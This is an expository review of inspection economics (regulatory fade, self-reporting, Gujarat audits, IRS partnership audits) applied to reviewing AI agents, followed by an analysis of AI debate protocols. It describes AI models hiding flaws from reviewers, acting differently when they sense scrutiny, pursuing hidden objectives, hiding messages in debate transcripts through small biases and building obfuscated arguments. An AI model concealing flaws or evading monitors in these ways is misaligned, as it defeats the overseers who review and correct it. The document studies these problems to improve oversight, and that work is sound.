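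The two rows of violation probabilities also show what Heyes calls "regulatory fade". A firm can take more care immediately, but it may need years to replace its plant with one that is harder to inspect. More frequent inspections therefore look successful at first but disappoint later. In this example, more thorough inspections achieve almost nothing at first, and most of their benefit comes as the firm gives up hiding. An evaluation soon after either change would favour more frequent inspections, even though more thorough ones work better in the long run.

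These numbers depend heavily on the choice of p. Here, each unit of hiding removes a growing share of the remaining chance of detection, and the firm can reduce that chance to zero if it buys enough. If each unit removed the same share, as with an exponential function, the firm would respond to more frequent inspections by hiding more, without changing its care. If each unit removed a shrinking share, more frequent inspections would help. With p = (1 + n/t)^(−2) and everything else unchanged, raising the frequency by 10% lowers the probability of a violation from about 61% to 60%.

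So whether frequent inspection backfires depends on how well hiding works in a particular setting, and Heyes gives examples of hiding rather than measurements of it. The case for thorough inspection is stronger because it does not depend on that condition, though it does require that thorough checks make hiding less effective. A second hour of review may expose padding that fooled a reviewer in the first ten minutes. But if nothing the reviewer can see contains evidence of a flaw, reviewing the same material for longer gives the agent no reason to stop hiding.

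A software team might have to choose between fully checking a quarter of an agent's changes and briefly checking all of them. If the agent's work is fixed, the better choice depends only on how quickly reviewers find flaws. If the agent can adapt, the team has an extra reason to prefer full checks, because short checks reward the agent for flaws that take slightly longer to find.

### Rewarding confession and punishing concealment

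An inspector can remove the reason for hiding instead of trying to detect what is hidden. Innes (2001), in *Violator Avoidance Activities and Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement*, studied rules that encourage violators to report themselves. He identified two advantages of these rules when offenders can hide: people who report themselves do not spend money on hiding, and the government can sometimes deter offences with less enforcement effort.

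In the earlier example, an offender who faced a $1,000 fine and chose to hide lost $40 on average. If the authorities offer a fixed penalty of $39 to anyone who confesses, the offender does better by confessing. Deterrence is almost unchanged, nobody spends $20 on hiding, and inspectors do not have to find the violation. But inspectors still have to look for violations among people who stay silent, because otherwise nobody would pay the $39.

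An organisation could treat an AI agent similarly by penalising a shortcut less if the agent reports it than if a reviewer discovers it. The smaller penalty would still have to outweigh what the agent gained from the shortcut, or the agent would benefit from taking shortcuts and reporting them. Reports also take time to read. If an agent could avoid penalties by flagging every line as possibly wrong, reading the flags would use up the review budget just as the agent's hiding did, so the organisation would also need to penalise flags that turn out to be unfounded.

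The more obvious response is to punish hiding itself. The legal scholar Chris Sanchirico argues in *Detection Avoidance* (2006) that this works less well than punishing ordinary offences. A penalty for fraud discourages fraud, but it gives those who still commit it more reason to cover it up. Similarly, a penalty for covering up discourages cover-ups, but it gives those who still attempt them more reason to hide the cover-up. Penalising that further concealment creates the same problem again, and so on without end.

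In theory, lawmakers could solve the problem by raising the penalty with each level of cover-up. A court would then have to tell a cover-up from a cover-up of a cover-up, while the defendant tried to make one look like the other. Sanchirico finds that US sentencing guidelines instead set lighter penalties for higher levels.

The same difficulty would arise in training. Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever a detector finds needless complexity in its code. Training would push the model towards plain code, but also towards complexity the detector misses, because that complexity goes unpenalised. A second detector, built to catch what the first one misses, would have the same weakness.

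Sanchirico would keep some penalties for hiding but rely more on procedures that make hiding less productive. Investigators can question a witness who has no notes while they keep their own, which makes a detailed false story harder to maintain. They can also offer deals to employees, some of whom will then secretly keep copies of documents that their employer wants destroyed. He adds that a procedure has to reduce what each additional unit of effort at hiding achieves, because an offender who only finds hiding harder may try harder. Heyes assumes that thorough inspections have this effect, which is why they work in his model.

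Some of these procedures would not transfer to AI. Asking several people about the same event helps expose lies because their false stories tend to differ, but several copies of one model might give the same false account without having agreed on it. A reviewer could still question a model about its work without giving it access to its earlier explanation, then compare its answers with that explanation.

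### More inspections and better audits in Gujarat

Two field experiments in the Indian state of Gujarat come close to comparing inspection frequency with inspection quality. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked on both with the state's pollution regulator, which oversees about 20,000 industrial plants.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, give early results from an experiment that doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of plants, from about two visits a year to four. Inspectors cited these plants for more violations and threatened more of them with closure. But pollution fell by only about 0.1 standard deviations relative to the other plants, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

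The other experiment changed the quality of checks. Larger plants in Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each plant chose its own auditor and often paid less than the measurements cost to take. The auditors' readings clustered just under the legal limit, while the true figures were usually higher. The researchers assigned auditors at random to 233 of 473 plants in two heavily polluted areas, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and had independent experts recheck 20% of their visits. In the second year they also paid a bonus for accuracy. The auditors became more truthful, and the plants reduced their pollution.

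Doubling g did little and raising p worked, which fits Heyes, but the researchers found no evidence that the plants with more inspections had responded by hiding more. They propose other explanations for the weak result. In 2013 they pointed out that an inspection is several steps away from a penalty. If f is small in practice, doubling g achieves little, whether or not plants hide anything.

In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) favour a different explanation. The extra inspections went to plants at random, while the regulator normally targeted those it suspected most. Half of all plants received less than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. The random visits found fewer extreme violators. In their model, targeted inspections reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random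 ones.

That finding also qualifies the case for random checks. Secret random sampling stops the inspected party from predicting a check, but it spends most of the budget on parties with little to hide. Targeting works better when the inspector has a useful signal of who is breaking the rules and the inspected party cannot easily manipulate it. The Gujarat regulator did well even though Duflo and colleagues judged its information about pollution poor. For AI review, the size of a change would be a risky signal, since an agent can split one large change into ten small ones.

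The audit experiment is stronger evidence for better checks, because pollution itself fell. But the researchers changed how auditors were assigned, paid and rechecked all at once, so nobody can tell which change mattered most. The changes also improved auditors' honesty more than the thoroughness of each inspection, so an organisation whose reviewers are honest but rushed might not see the same benefit.

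### Audits of large partnerships

US tax enforcement shows what can happen when an inspector with limited resources has to check complicated work for many years. A partnership usually pays no income tax. It passes its profits and losses to its partners, who report them on their own returns. Some of those partners are also partnerships, so income may flow through many levels, and sometimes in circles, before it reaches anyone who owes tax.

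In 2019, the US had 20,052 partnerships with at least $100 million in assets and 100 partners, nearly 600% more than in 2002, according to *Tax Enforcement* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress. The Internal Revenue Service audited 54 of their 2019 returns, or about one in 370.

From 2010 to 2018, more than 80% of the audits ended with no change to the return, twice the rate for large corporations. When an audit led to a change, the average adjustment was minus $264,000. GAO suggests that the IRS may not be choosing the riskiest returns or may not know how to find violations in these businesses.

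Honest returns would also produce audits that end with no change. But other figures suggest that there is unpaid tax to find. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which monitors the IRS, cites a study of complex partnerships in which each dollar spent on audits brought in $20. When examiners found a problem, the average adjustment was eight times that for large corporations. The study may cover different partnerships from GAO's, so the two results do not necessarily conflict. Together they are consistent with violations that are large but hard to find, and that poorly targeted or shallow audits usually miss.

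Coverage has continued to fall. TIGTA's *The IRS Has Yet to Develop a Successful Strategy* (2026) covers a broader group, partnerships with at least $10 million in assets. These partnerships filed 140,577 returns for 2011 and 334,686 for 2023, while the share that the IRS examined fell from 2.7% to less than 0.1%. The IRS could still examine some of the 2023 returns, but the rate had already fallen to 0.1% for 2019.

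Those percentages imply about 3,800 examinations for 2011 and fewer than 340 for 2023. If the IRS had kept doing about 3,800, the growth in returns alone would have reduced the rate to about 1.1%. The rest of the decline, to less than 0.1%, came from the IRS doing fewer examinations, which officials blame on a lack of resources. We can't tell from these totals whether the review budget for partnerships shrank, each examination used more of it, or both.

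A violator can benefit from delay without any elaborate hiding, as one IRS campaign shows. In October 2023 the IRS wrote to 483 partnerships with unexplained discrepancies on their balance sheets, to identify returns that might need an examination. It accepted 138 replies and rejected 182, and 163 partnerships did not answer. In April 2024 officials decided not to examine any of the partnerships over their responses, because they lacked staff and the legal deadline was too close. So the 345 partnerships that had given no satisfactory explanation, 71% of the total, faced no examination as a result. The IRS caused part of the delay itself, since TIGTA found that the campaign included duplicate steps.

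Partnerships may not have become complicated to avoid audits. Businesses have other reasons to choose the form, including avoiding the corporate income tax, and 84% of the large partnerships in GAO's data were in finance, insurance, real estate or leasing, where layered ownership is common. The complexity has a similar effect on the inspector whatever the motive.

Congress reduced the cost of a check by changing the procedure. Until 2018, the IRS had to carry each correction through to the individual partners, who could number in the thousands. A 2015 law allowed it to assess most corrections against the partnership itself and gave one representative authority to act for all the partners. This is the kind of remedy Sanchirico recommends, because it removes some of the protection that extra partners provided. The law did not restore coverage, because the budget for examinations remained too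 small.

The IRS has since tried something closer to Heyes's advice. It used a machine-learning model to help select 82 returns from the largest partnerships, and specialists identified the high-risk areas before examiners began. Most of these examinations were still open in December 2025, so it is too early to know whether fewer, better-prepared audits find more. The programme for partnerships and similar businesses, whose staff would expand the approach, also lost more than a fifth of its 1,079 employees during 2025.

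### When the inspected party is an AI model

Heyes's quantities have rough equivalents in AI review. Care is whatever makes an agent's work less likely to contain a flaw, and hiding is whatever makes a flaw harder to find. Inspection frequency is the share of work that reviewers check, thoroughness is the depth of each check, and the fine is the training penalty for a discovered flaw.

The central mechanism also applies to training, even if the model doesn't plan anything. If training penalises only the flaws that reviewers find, a model can improve its score by producing fewer flaws or by producing ones that reviewers miss. Training will tend towards whichever is easier to learn. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, rewarding a model for approval made its wrong answers more convincing without making it noticeably better at the task.

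The comparison with a factory is weakest on the cost of hiding. A factory has to buy land or replace machinery, but a model can add a needless layer of code for a fraction of a cent, which its operator pays. Making its work easy to check may even reduce a model's accuracy. When Kirchner and colleagues trained a model only for correct answers, its solutions became harder to read, and training it for checkable solutions achieved only half the gain in accuracy. No study has measured γ for an AI model, but these results suggest that it could be close to zero, or negative.

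In the illustration, lowering the price of hiding by 10% raises the probability of a violation from 80% to 99%. If hiding is free, the firm hides enough to make detection impossible and takes no care. More frequent or more thorough inspections then no longer help, and neither do higher fines. Heyes's favourable result for thoroughness doesn't apply, because it assumes that the firm weighs the cost of hiding against its benefit, and here hiding costs nothing.

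The outlook improves if some checks work however hard the firm tries to hide. Suppose hiding is free but can never push the chance of detection, p, below 30%. The firm hides as much as it can, and the conventional results return because it cannot lower p any further. Using the same function for care, the probability of a violation is about 87%. Raising the frequency of inspections by 10% lowers it to 85%, and raising the minimum chance of detection from 30% to 40% lowers it to 79%.

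For an AI agent, a minimum like this might come from tests that the agent cannot see or alter, or from requiring work in a form that a simple program can verify. Such checks cover only the flaws they were built to find. A test suite can show that a function returns the right values on thousands of inputs and still miss a security hole. Where no such check exists, the overseer could try to discourage hiding, for instance by penalizing complex submissions.

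Regulatory fade may also happen faster, because a developer may train a new version of a model within months, while a factory takes years to replace its equipment. If a team doubles its spot checks and finds fewer flaws, it should measure again after the next round of training, using a deeper search than its ordinary reviews. The model's parameters do not change between training runs, but its behavior may still change if it can detect from its instructions or from reviewers' comments how closely people are checking its work.

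Unlike an environmental inspector, an overseer of AI agents can run the same agent on the same task many times, plant a known flaw to see whether reviewers find it, or examine the agent's internal activity. The regulator in Heyes's examples had to inspect from outside, while a developer controls the system being inspected. In Anthropic's auditing game, only the teams with access to the model's parameters and training data found the model's hidden objective. Such access is thoroughness in Heyes's sense only if the model has not also learned to hide from it. Developers can protect that advantage by keeping some of their inspection tools out of training, so that training never rewards the model for getting past them.

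## How much of a long argument must a debate judge read?

In theory, a debate judge needs to read very little. If one AI system writes out every step of its argument and a second system names a step it believes is wrong, the judge can settle the dispute by checking that step alone. Doubling the length of the argument then adds about one bit to the judge's reading, so the first system gains little by making its work longer. This assumes that the second system can find the error and that the judge can reliably assess the disputed step, but experiments so far suggest that neither is guaranteed.

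### Narrowing a dispute to one point

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game for two AI systems and a human judge. Each system answers a question, and the two then take turns making short statements. The judge then decides which one gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game, and Irving and colleagues say this claim has to be tested in each setting.

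*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows how debate might work for a large pull request. One system writes the code and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input, and the writer defends it by tracing the function step by step. The reviewer then disputes one step, a call to a library function. The writer cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the production system runs a different version. The judge only has to look up which version is installed.

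The debate stays short because it follows a single line of disagreement. A full defense of the pull request would cover every function and every possible objection, but the reviewer has to win on only one objection. The author cannot avoid a disputed point by changing the subject, because a debater who abandons one loses.

Counting prime numbers shows how quickly debaters can narrow a dispute. Suppose one debater, Alice, gives a count of the primes below about a million, along with separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If her total is wrong and the two counts add up to it, at least one of them must be wrong, and her opponent, Bob, says which one. Alice splits that half again, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge checks whether that number is prime and whether Alice's counts added up along the way.

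In 2018 language models could not yet hold such debates, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that saw only six pixels of each image. From six random pixels, it identified 59.4% of the digits. The researchers then had two programs take turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The true digit won 88.9% of the time, but only 74.4% when the dishonest program did not have to name its false digit in advance.

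### Cross-examination

Cross-examination takes that commitment further by making one debater write down the entire argument before the other responds. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues described the idea in *Writeup*, after research at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) use cross-examination to calculate how much a judge has to read. They define a problem's debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits that is always enough for the judge to read.

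They represent a computation as a circuit of simple gates. Each gate takes two bits and produces one, following a fixed rule such as "output 1 only if both inputs are 1". All parties know the layout of the circuit. The debate then has three steps:

1. Alice claims that the circuit gives a certain answer, and writes down the output of every gate.
2. Bob either accepts her work or names one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs.
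3. The judge reads the location Bob gave, the output Alice wrote for that gate and the gate's two inputs. If the output breaks the gate's rule, Bob wins. Otherwise Alice wins.

(Bob can also win by pointing to the last gate if the output Alice wrote there contradicts the answer she claimed.)

If every gate's output followed from its inputs, the final answer would be correct, so a false answer requires at least one faulty gate. Bob can find one by running the circuit himself. If Alice is honest, no gate is faulty and any accusation fails.

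For a circuit of s gates, the judge reads at most log₂(s) + 3 bits. The first log₂(s) bits are the address of the gate Bob names. For a circuit of a million gates, 20 bits are enough. The other three bits are the gate's output and its two inputs.

| Gates in the computation | Most bits the judge has to read |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 13 |
| 1 million | 23 |
| 1 billion | 33 |
| 1 trillion | 43 |

The paper's main theorem is that a judge who reads a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length can decide exactly the problems in a much larger class, called PSPACE/poly. Roughly, these are problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it runs for an extremely long time. (The "/poly" means the computer also gets some extra information that depends only on the input's length.)

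Some of these computations are too long for anyone to write out, so the debaters first hold an ordinary debate to narrow the dispute, as in the prime-counting example. Alice then writes out the calculation the judge would make to decide who won, and Bob names a faulty step in it.

*Debate is efficient with your time* puts the judge's reading at around 20 bits for an input of a million bits, however complex the problem. That is the minimum for any problem whose answer depends on every bit of the input, but some problems may need more. For example, if deciding the winner of the ordinary debate took a trillion gates, the judge would have to read up to 43 bits, which is still very little.

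### What this does for the review budget

Cross-examination almost removes the advantage an agent gets from length. In the software team's case, doubling the time each change took to check halved coverage. With cross-examination, doubling a million-gate computation raises the judge's reading from 23 bits to 24. Padding an argument with correct but unnecessary steps also barely helps the agent, because the judge never reads them.

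More claims still use up more of the review budget, because separate claims can require separate verdicts. An agent that could no longer gain from making its submissions longer might therefore make more submissions. A critic could also waste the judge's time by disputing everything. Each baseless objection would lose it a debate, but that deters the critic only if losing matters to it, which raises the same questions about penalties as in inspection games.

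### Can the critic find the error?

The theorems assume that both debaters have unlimited computing power. For a single circuit, the debaters need only enough to run it, but for the hardest problems in PSPACE/poly they may need far more than any real system has. The paper leaves open whether the judge would still need to read so little with realistic debaters, and whether debates between actual language models follow the predicted pattern.

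*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) questions the assumptions that the two systems are equally able and that one of them is truthful. A developer can match their abilities by using two copies of the same model, as Irving and colleagues suggested, but the copies are likely to miss some of the same errors. If Bob overlooks the faulty gate, the judge has no reason to look at it.

The best evidence on the critic's role comes from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), which tested five pairs of AI models on programming and logic problems. In each pair, the stronger model proposed a solution and also acted as the critic, while the weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the judge heard only from the proposer.

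Adding a critic improved the judge's score, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, by about 7 to 16 percentage points in three of the five judge-critic pairs. It made no detectable difference in the other two. In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge did less checking once a critic was involved and tended to summarise its objections instead of testing them.

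Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment cannot show which matters more. The successful pairs also contained the most capable models. But the result fits the theory, which requires the critic to be able to find errors the judge would miss, and the judge to check the disputed step instead of comparing speeches.

When Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals and kept only the opening statements, the judges did about equally well. An organisation could therefore start with a single critique rather than several rounds of debate, at least on problems like these. But the judges saw every solution in full, so the study did not test whether reading only a small part would have been enough.

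### Bits are not minutes

The number of bits a judge reads is a poor measure of the judge's effort. Of the 23 bits in the million-gate example, 20 only identify which gate to check, and checking it takes no expertise. Real disputes end in questions such as whether a library behaves as its documentation describes, and the judge may need an hour to reach an answer that may be only one bit, yes or no.

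Irving and colleagues raised this question in 2018 with the example of a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a field of mathematics the judge had never studied. The debaters might narrow the debate to one logical inference that the judge could check without knowing what all the terms meant. Whether people can check such inferences reliably is an empirical question. People also tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, so an honest debater could lose by relying on a true premise that the judge rejects.

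*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence. Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technical subject, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words, so participants had at most about 600 words to read.

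Reading a debate raised participants' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. The starting figure was low partly because the researchers had arranged for about half of the participants to begin with a mistaken belief about the subject. Hearing from a single AI adviser that argued for one answer brought no improvement. More than two in five people still chose the wrong statement after reading a debate, so short reading did not ensure a correct verdict, perhaps because these debates did not have to end in a fact that the judge could check.

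Using several judges may help, but each extra judge uses more of the review budget. When Carro and colleagues combined people's answers in a weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. AI judges would be cheaper, but debate did not help all of them. In tests where the researchers gave the models no prior belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

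In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), a study of claims about COVID-19, human judges took about 11 minutes per debate. At that rate, the software team could judge 200 changes in about 37 hours, within its weekly budget, even if a full check of each change took an hour. But the team could count on that saving only if the 11-minute verdicts were as reliable as the hour-long checks, and no study has shown that they are.

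### Debaters with limited computing power

An honest debater is of little use if it needs an infeasible amount of computation to win. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) designed protocols in which the honest debater can beat a dishonest opponent that has unlimited computing power. The honest debater needs only slightly more computation than it would take to solve the problem without convincing anyone.

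These protocols also allow human judgment to be part of the computation. For example, no formal rule determines whether each passage of a legal contract is acceptable, so some steps in reviewing one amount to asking a person. The debaters predict what people would answer, and the judge asks real people only about the disputed step. If people always gave the same answer to the same question, the judge would need the same number of human judgments for a contract of any length.

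The debater has to write out the whole argument in a form that people could check, given enough time. For a pull request, this would mean documenting how and why each piece of code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. The judge reads almost none of this, but the debater has to produce it and the critic has to search it. The method therefore saves human time but uses more computation.

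Some problems have no written argument of manageable length. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes doubly-efficient debate as solving a more limited class of problems. Debates that break a claim into smaller claims as they go can avoid writing out the whole argument, but they are vulnerable to obfuscated arguments, whose flaws neither debater can find with reasonable effort.

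The protocol uses human judgments during training. Once the system is in use, the models still debate, but nobody judges the debate, and users trust the first model's output unless the second points out a flaw. This takes no reviewer time, but it depends on training having made the first model honest and the second a competent critic.

### When people disagree

People often answer the same question differently. In Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras's example, a researcher asks an AI system to review the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn. The system leaves out a study because of a flaw in the study's methods, and estimates that 75% of people would agree that the flaw exists. If the critic disputes the estimate, the judge asks a sample of people. The system wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

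How close it has to be depends on how much small errors affect the final conclusion. The paper measures this effect with a constant, K. If the probability of a "yes" to each question changes by at most one percentage point, the probability of a "yes" from the whole computation changes by less than K percentage points.

Suppose the system asks 1,000 people a yes-or-no question. If it reports the average, the result has low sensitivity, because a one-point error in each person's probability of answering "yes" shifts the expected average by at most one point. If it instead reports whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even, the result has very high sensitivity, because a 1% chance of error in each answer makes the result no better than a coin toss.

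The number of human judgments grows with the square of K, so doubling K quadruples the number needed. This is because the judge has to measure people's opinions twice as precisely when K doubles. Opinion polls work the same way. A pollster needs about 385 answers for a margin of error of five points, and about 1,540 for a margin of two and a half.

The constants in the proof are so large that the protocol requires about 20 million human judgments to settle one dispute when K = 1, and about 80 million when K = 2. These constants were chosen to make the proof work, not to run a real debate, and the computer-checked version uses different ones. Even so, a constant number of judgments can be far more than any organisation can collect.

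One run of the protocol guarantees only a 60% chance of a correct verdict. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result makes the verdict more reliable, but each repetition can require more human judgments.

The method saves effort only if K is well below the square root of the number of steps, which is 1,000 for an argument of a million steps. An agent that cannot use up the review budget by making its argument longer might therefore do so by making the conclusion depend on many close calls. The overseer could allow for a higher K, which requires more judgments, or keep K low and lose the guarantee for such arguments.

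The same problem arises without a critic. Chen and colleagues designed protocols in which a single AI system proves its work to the judge. These protocols work if the conclusion stays the same when a small share of the human answers are wrong. In the version that needs the fewest human judgments, the number is proportional to one divided by that share, so an argument that can tolerate 1% wrong answers needs ten times as many judgments as one that can tolerate 10%. If the conclusion depends on every answer being right, the judge may have to check them all.

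### What else a transcript conveys

A debate can reach the correct verdict and still influence people in ways the overseer did not intend. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater could prove that it is, while choosing evidence that suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage. The judge would reach the correct verdict but might also form a belief about the cause, which nobody had debated.

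Holland and colleagues study a simple version of this in the protocol for uncertain human judgments. At each step, the debater is supposed to report the probability of a particular result, but it adds a tiny bias, upwards if some hidden fact is true and downwards if it is false. With K = 1, any bias below about 0.04 percentage points barely changes the debater's chance of winning, because the critic and the judge cannot distinguish it from ordinary sampling error.

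One biased report conveys almost no information, but the information adds up over many reports. Holland and colleagues prove that it grows at least in proportion to the number of steps times the square of the bias, until the transcript reveals a substantial part of the hidden fact. Reaching that point could take millions of steps at a bias of 0.04 points. A longer argument therefore gives a debater more room to convey something else, while adding almost nothing to what the judge reads.

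A judge who read only one disputed step would learn little of a message hidden in the transcript. The risk is greater when an organisation keeps whole transcripts for audits or reuses them. The result is a mathematical proof about one strategy. It concerns how much information the transcript contains, not whether anyone notices that information or changes their mind because of it.

As a partial remedy, the critic can also challenge the average error over a series of recent steps. Random errors tend to cancel out in the average, leaving any steady bias. Averaging over 100 steps can reveal a bias one-tenth as large, but the judge must check 100 reports instead of one. The check would also miss a debater like the one in the bridge example if it reported only accurate facts and misled the judge by choosing which ones to mention.

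## What if neither debater can find the flaw?

If neither debater can find the flaw in a long argument, an ordinary debate can't distinguish it from a correct one. Newer protocols avoid this problem by limiting how far a conclusion may depend on a few of its supporting claims. The limit keeps the number of checks manageable, but it also prevents an honest system from defending some true conclusions.

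### Flaws that nobody can locate

The researchers who developed cross-examination also found that it does not stop obfuscated arguments. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate.

The finding comes from debates between people about physics problems involving icebergs, a circular train track, a ball on a string and the like. To qualify, judges had to answer five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the main problems would be hard for them. Each debater supported an answer with a few subclaims, then supported a disputed subclaim with more subclaims, repeating this until they reached something the judge could assess.

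A dishonest debater can exploit this format, for example in a dispute about a large number. RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number, the product of two large primes that nobody has publicly identified. Suppose two debaters disagree about whether it has any factors other than 1 and itself. The honest debater runs a fast test that shows it does, and gives a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater says it has none, claiming that there is no such factor below some number X and none above it, and picks X so that either claim seems equally likely to be the false one.

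The honest debater knows that at least one of the claims is false but can't tell which without knowing something about the factors. Whichever range they examine next, the dishonest debater splits it again. The dishonest debater can also make the same complaint, that the honest proof must contain a mistake but it is hard to say where.

The judge then sees two long arguments, and each debater claims that the other's contains a hidden error. Suppose each argument has 1,000 steps, and the only false step is in the dishonest one. A judge who checks 50 random steps of each has a 95% chance of finding no error in either.

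Barnes and Christiano did not expect this trick to fool a judge. An honest debater could explain that finding factors is much harder than checking the proof, so a failure to find a factor means little. The honest debater had no such explanation for the physics arguments. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics problem they had studied.

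Honest arguments could be just as unwieldy. Some already had about 30 claims before the debaters had written out half of the argument. The debaters' estimates for the final claims differed by at most four percentage points (about 100% versus 96%), and a judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater.

Barnes and Christiano also give a general recipe for obfuscation. To defend a false statement F, a debater picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, then claims both "A" and "if A, then F". The first claim is false if A is false, and the second is false if A is true, so exactly one of the two is false. Splitting each claim again in a similar way gives four claims, of which one is false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, only one of them false, so each is almost certainly true.

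Barnes and Christiano give worked examples from the physics debates rather than success rates, and they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in the arguments. But the recipe for such arguments does not depend on physics, so the problem is less likely to be specific to their questions.

They concluded that a judge can trust a large argument only if a random search would find any flaw in it. A random search can do this if the argument is short enough to search, or if the conclusion could be false only when many steps are false. A judge with enough budget to check most of the steps hardly needs a debate, since the debaters could write out the whole argument for a model trained to check it as a person would.

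### Putting probabilities on the subclaims

Prover-estimator debate no longer requires the critic to locate the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed it in 2025 and published a corrected version in July 2026. The prover, Alice, defends an answer. The estimator, Bob, only has to say how likely each part of her argument is to be true:

1. Alice gives her answer to the question, and Bob gives a probability that the claim in question is true.
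2. Alice splits the claim into subclaims from which its truth or falsity follows.
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim, taking into account the answers to the earlier ones.
4. Alice picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
5. That subclaim becomes the new topic, and the debaters repeat steps 2 to 4. At the end, a person judges the last subclaim.

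Alice gains and Bob loses when his probabilities are wrong in the direction she predicted. The middle rounds check whether his probabilities for the new subclaims agree with the one he gave for the claim they support, and the last round checks his probabilities against the human judgment. The stakes rise each round, so an error found late outweighs everything before it.

Suppose Alice's claim rests on ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. In an ordinary debate, Bob would have a one-in-ten chance of challenging the false one. Here he can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low, she will be right nine times out of ten, but she gains only 0.1 each time because the estimate was ten points off. The one time in ten that she is wrong, she loses 0.9. Her average gain is zero, and the same is true if she always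 says that 90% is too high.

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, compare a flaw that neither debater can find to bugs in a pull request that puts all its logic in one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but the reviewer and the author may both be unable to locate them. The reviewer might fail if required to name a faulty line, but would not have to approve the change if allowed to express doubt about each part.

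### How an honest argument can fail

Bob can use the same method against an honest Alice. Suppose all ten subclaims are true, but Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. That would make Alice's main claim certainly wrong, yet Bob's probability for each subclaim is only ten percentage points too low. With 1,000 subclaims, each probability would be a tenth of a point too low, and Alice would have almost no error to expose in any one of them.

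The protocol therefore guarantees an honest Alice a win only if her argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims' probabilities have a limited effect on the conclusion's probability. In the corrected version, an argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the subclaims' probabilities change the conclusion's probability by at most ρ × ε. If the conclusion requires ten subclaims to all be true, ρ is 10.

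The correction was about which probabilities to measure. A subclaim's marginal probability is its overall chance of being true, and its conditional probability is its chance of being true given the answers to earlier subclaims. The original condition limited errors in the conditional probabilities but did not account for errors that tend to occur together.

Suppose Alice makes 99 subclaims, all of them true, and her conclusion holds if a majority are true. Bob says there is a 5% chance that all 99 are false and a 95% chance that all are true. His probability for each subclaim is only five points too low, but so is his probability for the conclusion. If the errors were independent, a 5% chance of error in each subclaim would almost never overturn the majority. The original condition required errors to shrink from subclaims to conclusion, which is impossible once they can occur together. The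 corrected condition allows errors to grow by a factor of up to ρ at each step.

### What the proofs guarantee

By the protocol's completeness result, an honest Alice can secure a minimum average reward however Bob plays, provided that her argument is stable and she knows the right answer to every subclaim that may come up. With d levels of subclaims, the minimum is 1/ρ^(d+1) of the stake in the last round, or 1/4,096 of it for ρ = 4 and d = 5.

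The soundness result covers a dishonest Alice. For any strategy she uses, some Bob can limit her average reward to at most the same minimum multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error. She therefore does best by answering correctly. The result holds even if her argument is unstable, so instability does not help a dishonest Alice, though an honest Alice may lose her reward because of it.

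Several limits matter in practice:

- The guarantee holds on average over many questions. Alice could still win with a wrong answer to a particular one.
- Bob's strategy depends on Alice's, so a developer would have to keep retraining Bob as Alice changes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend several updates to Bob for each update to Alice.
- The proof constructs Bob by correcting him repeatedly against the true answers, which nobody has in a real case. It shows that a suitable Bob of manageable size exists, but training might not find him.
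- Bob's computation grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in a split, because the proof gives him a probability for every combination of answers. Ten subclaims have 1,024 combinations, and 99 have about 6 × 10²⁹.

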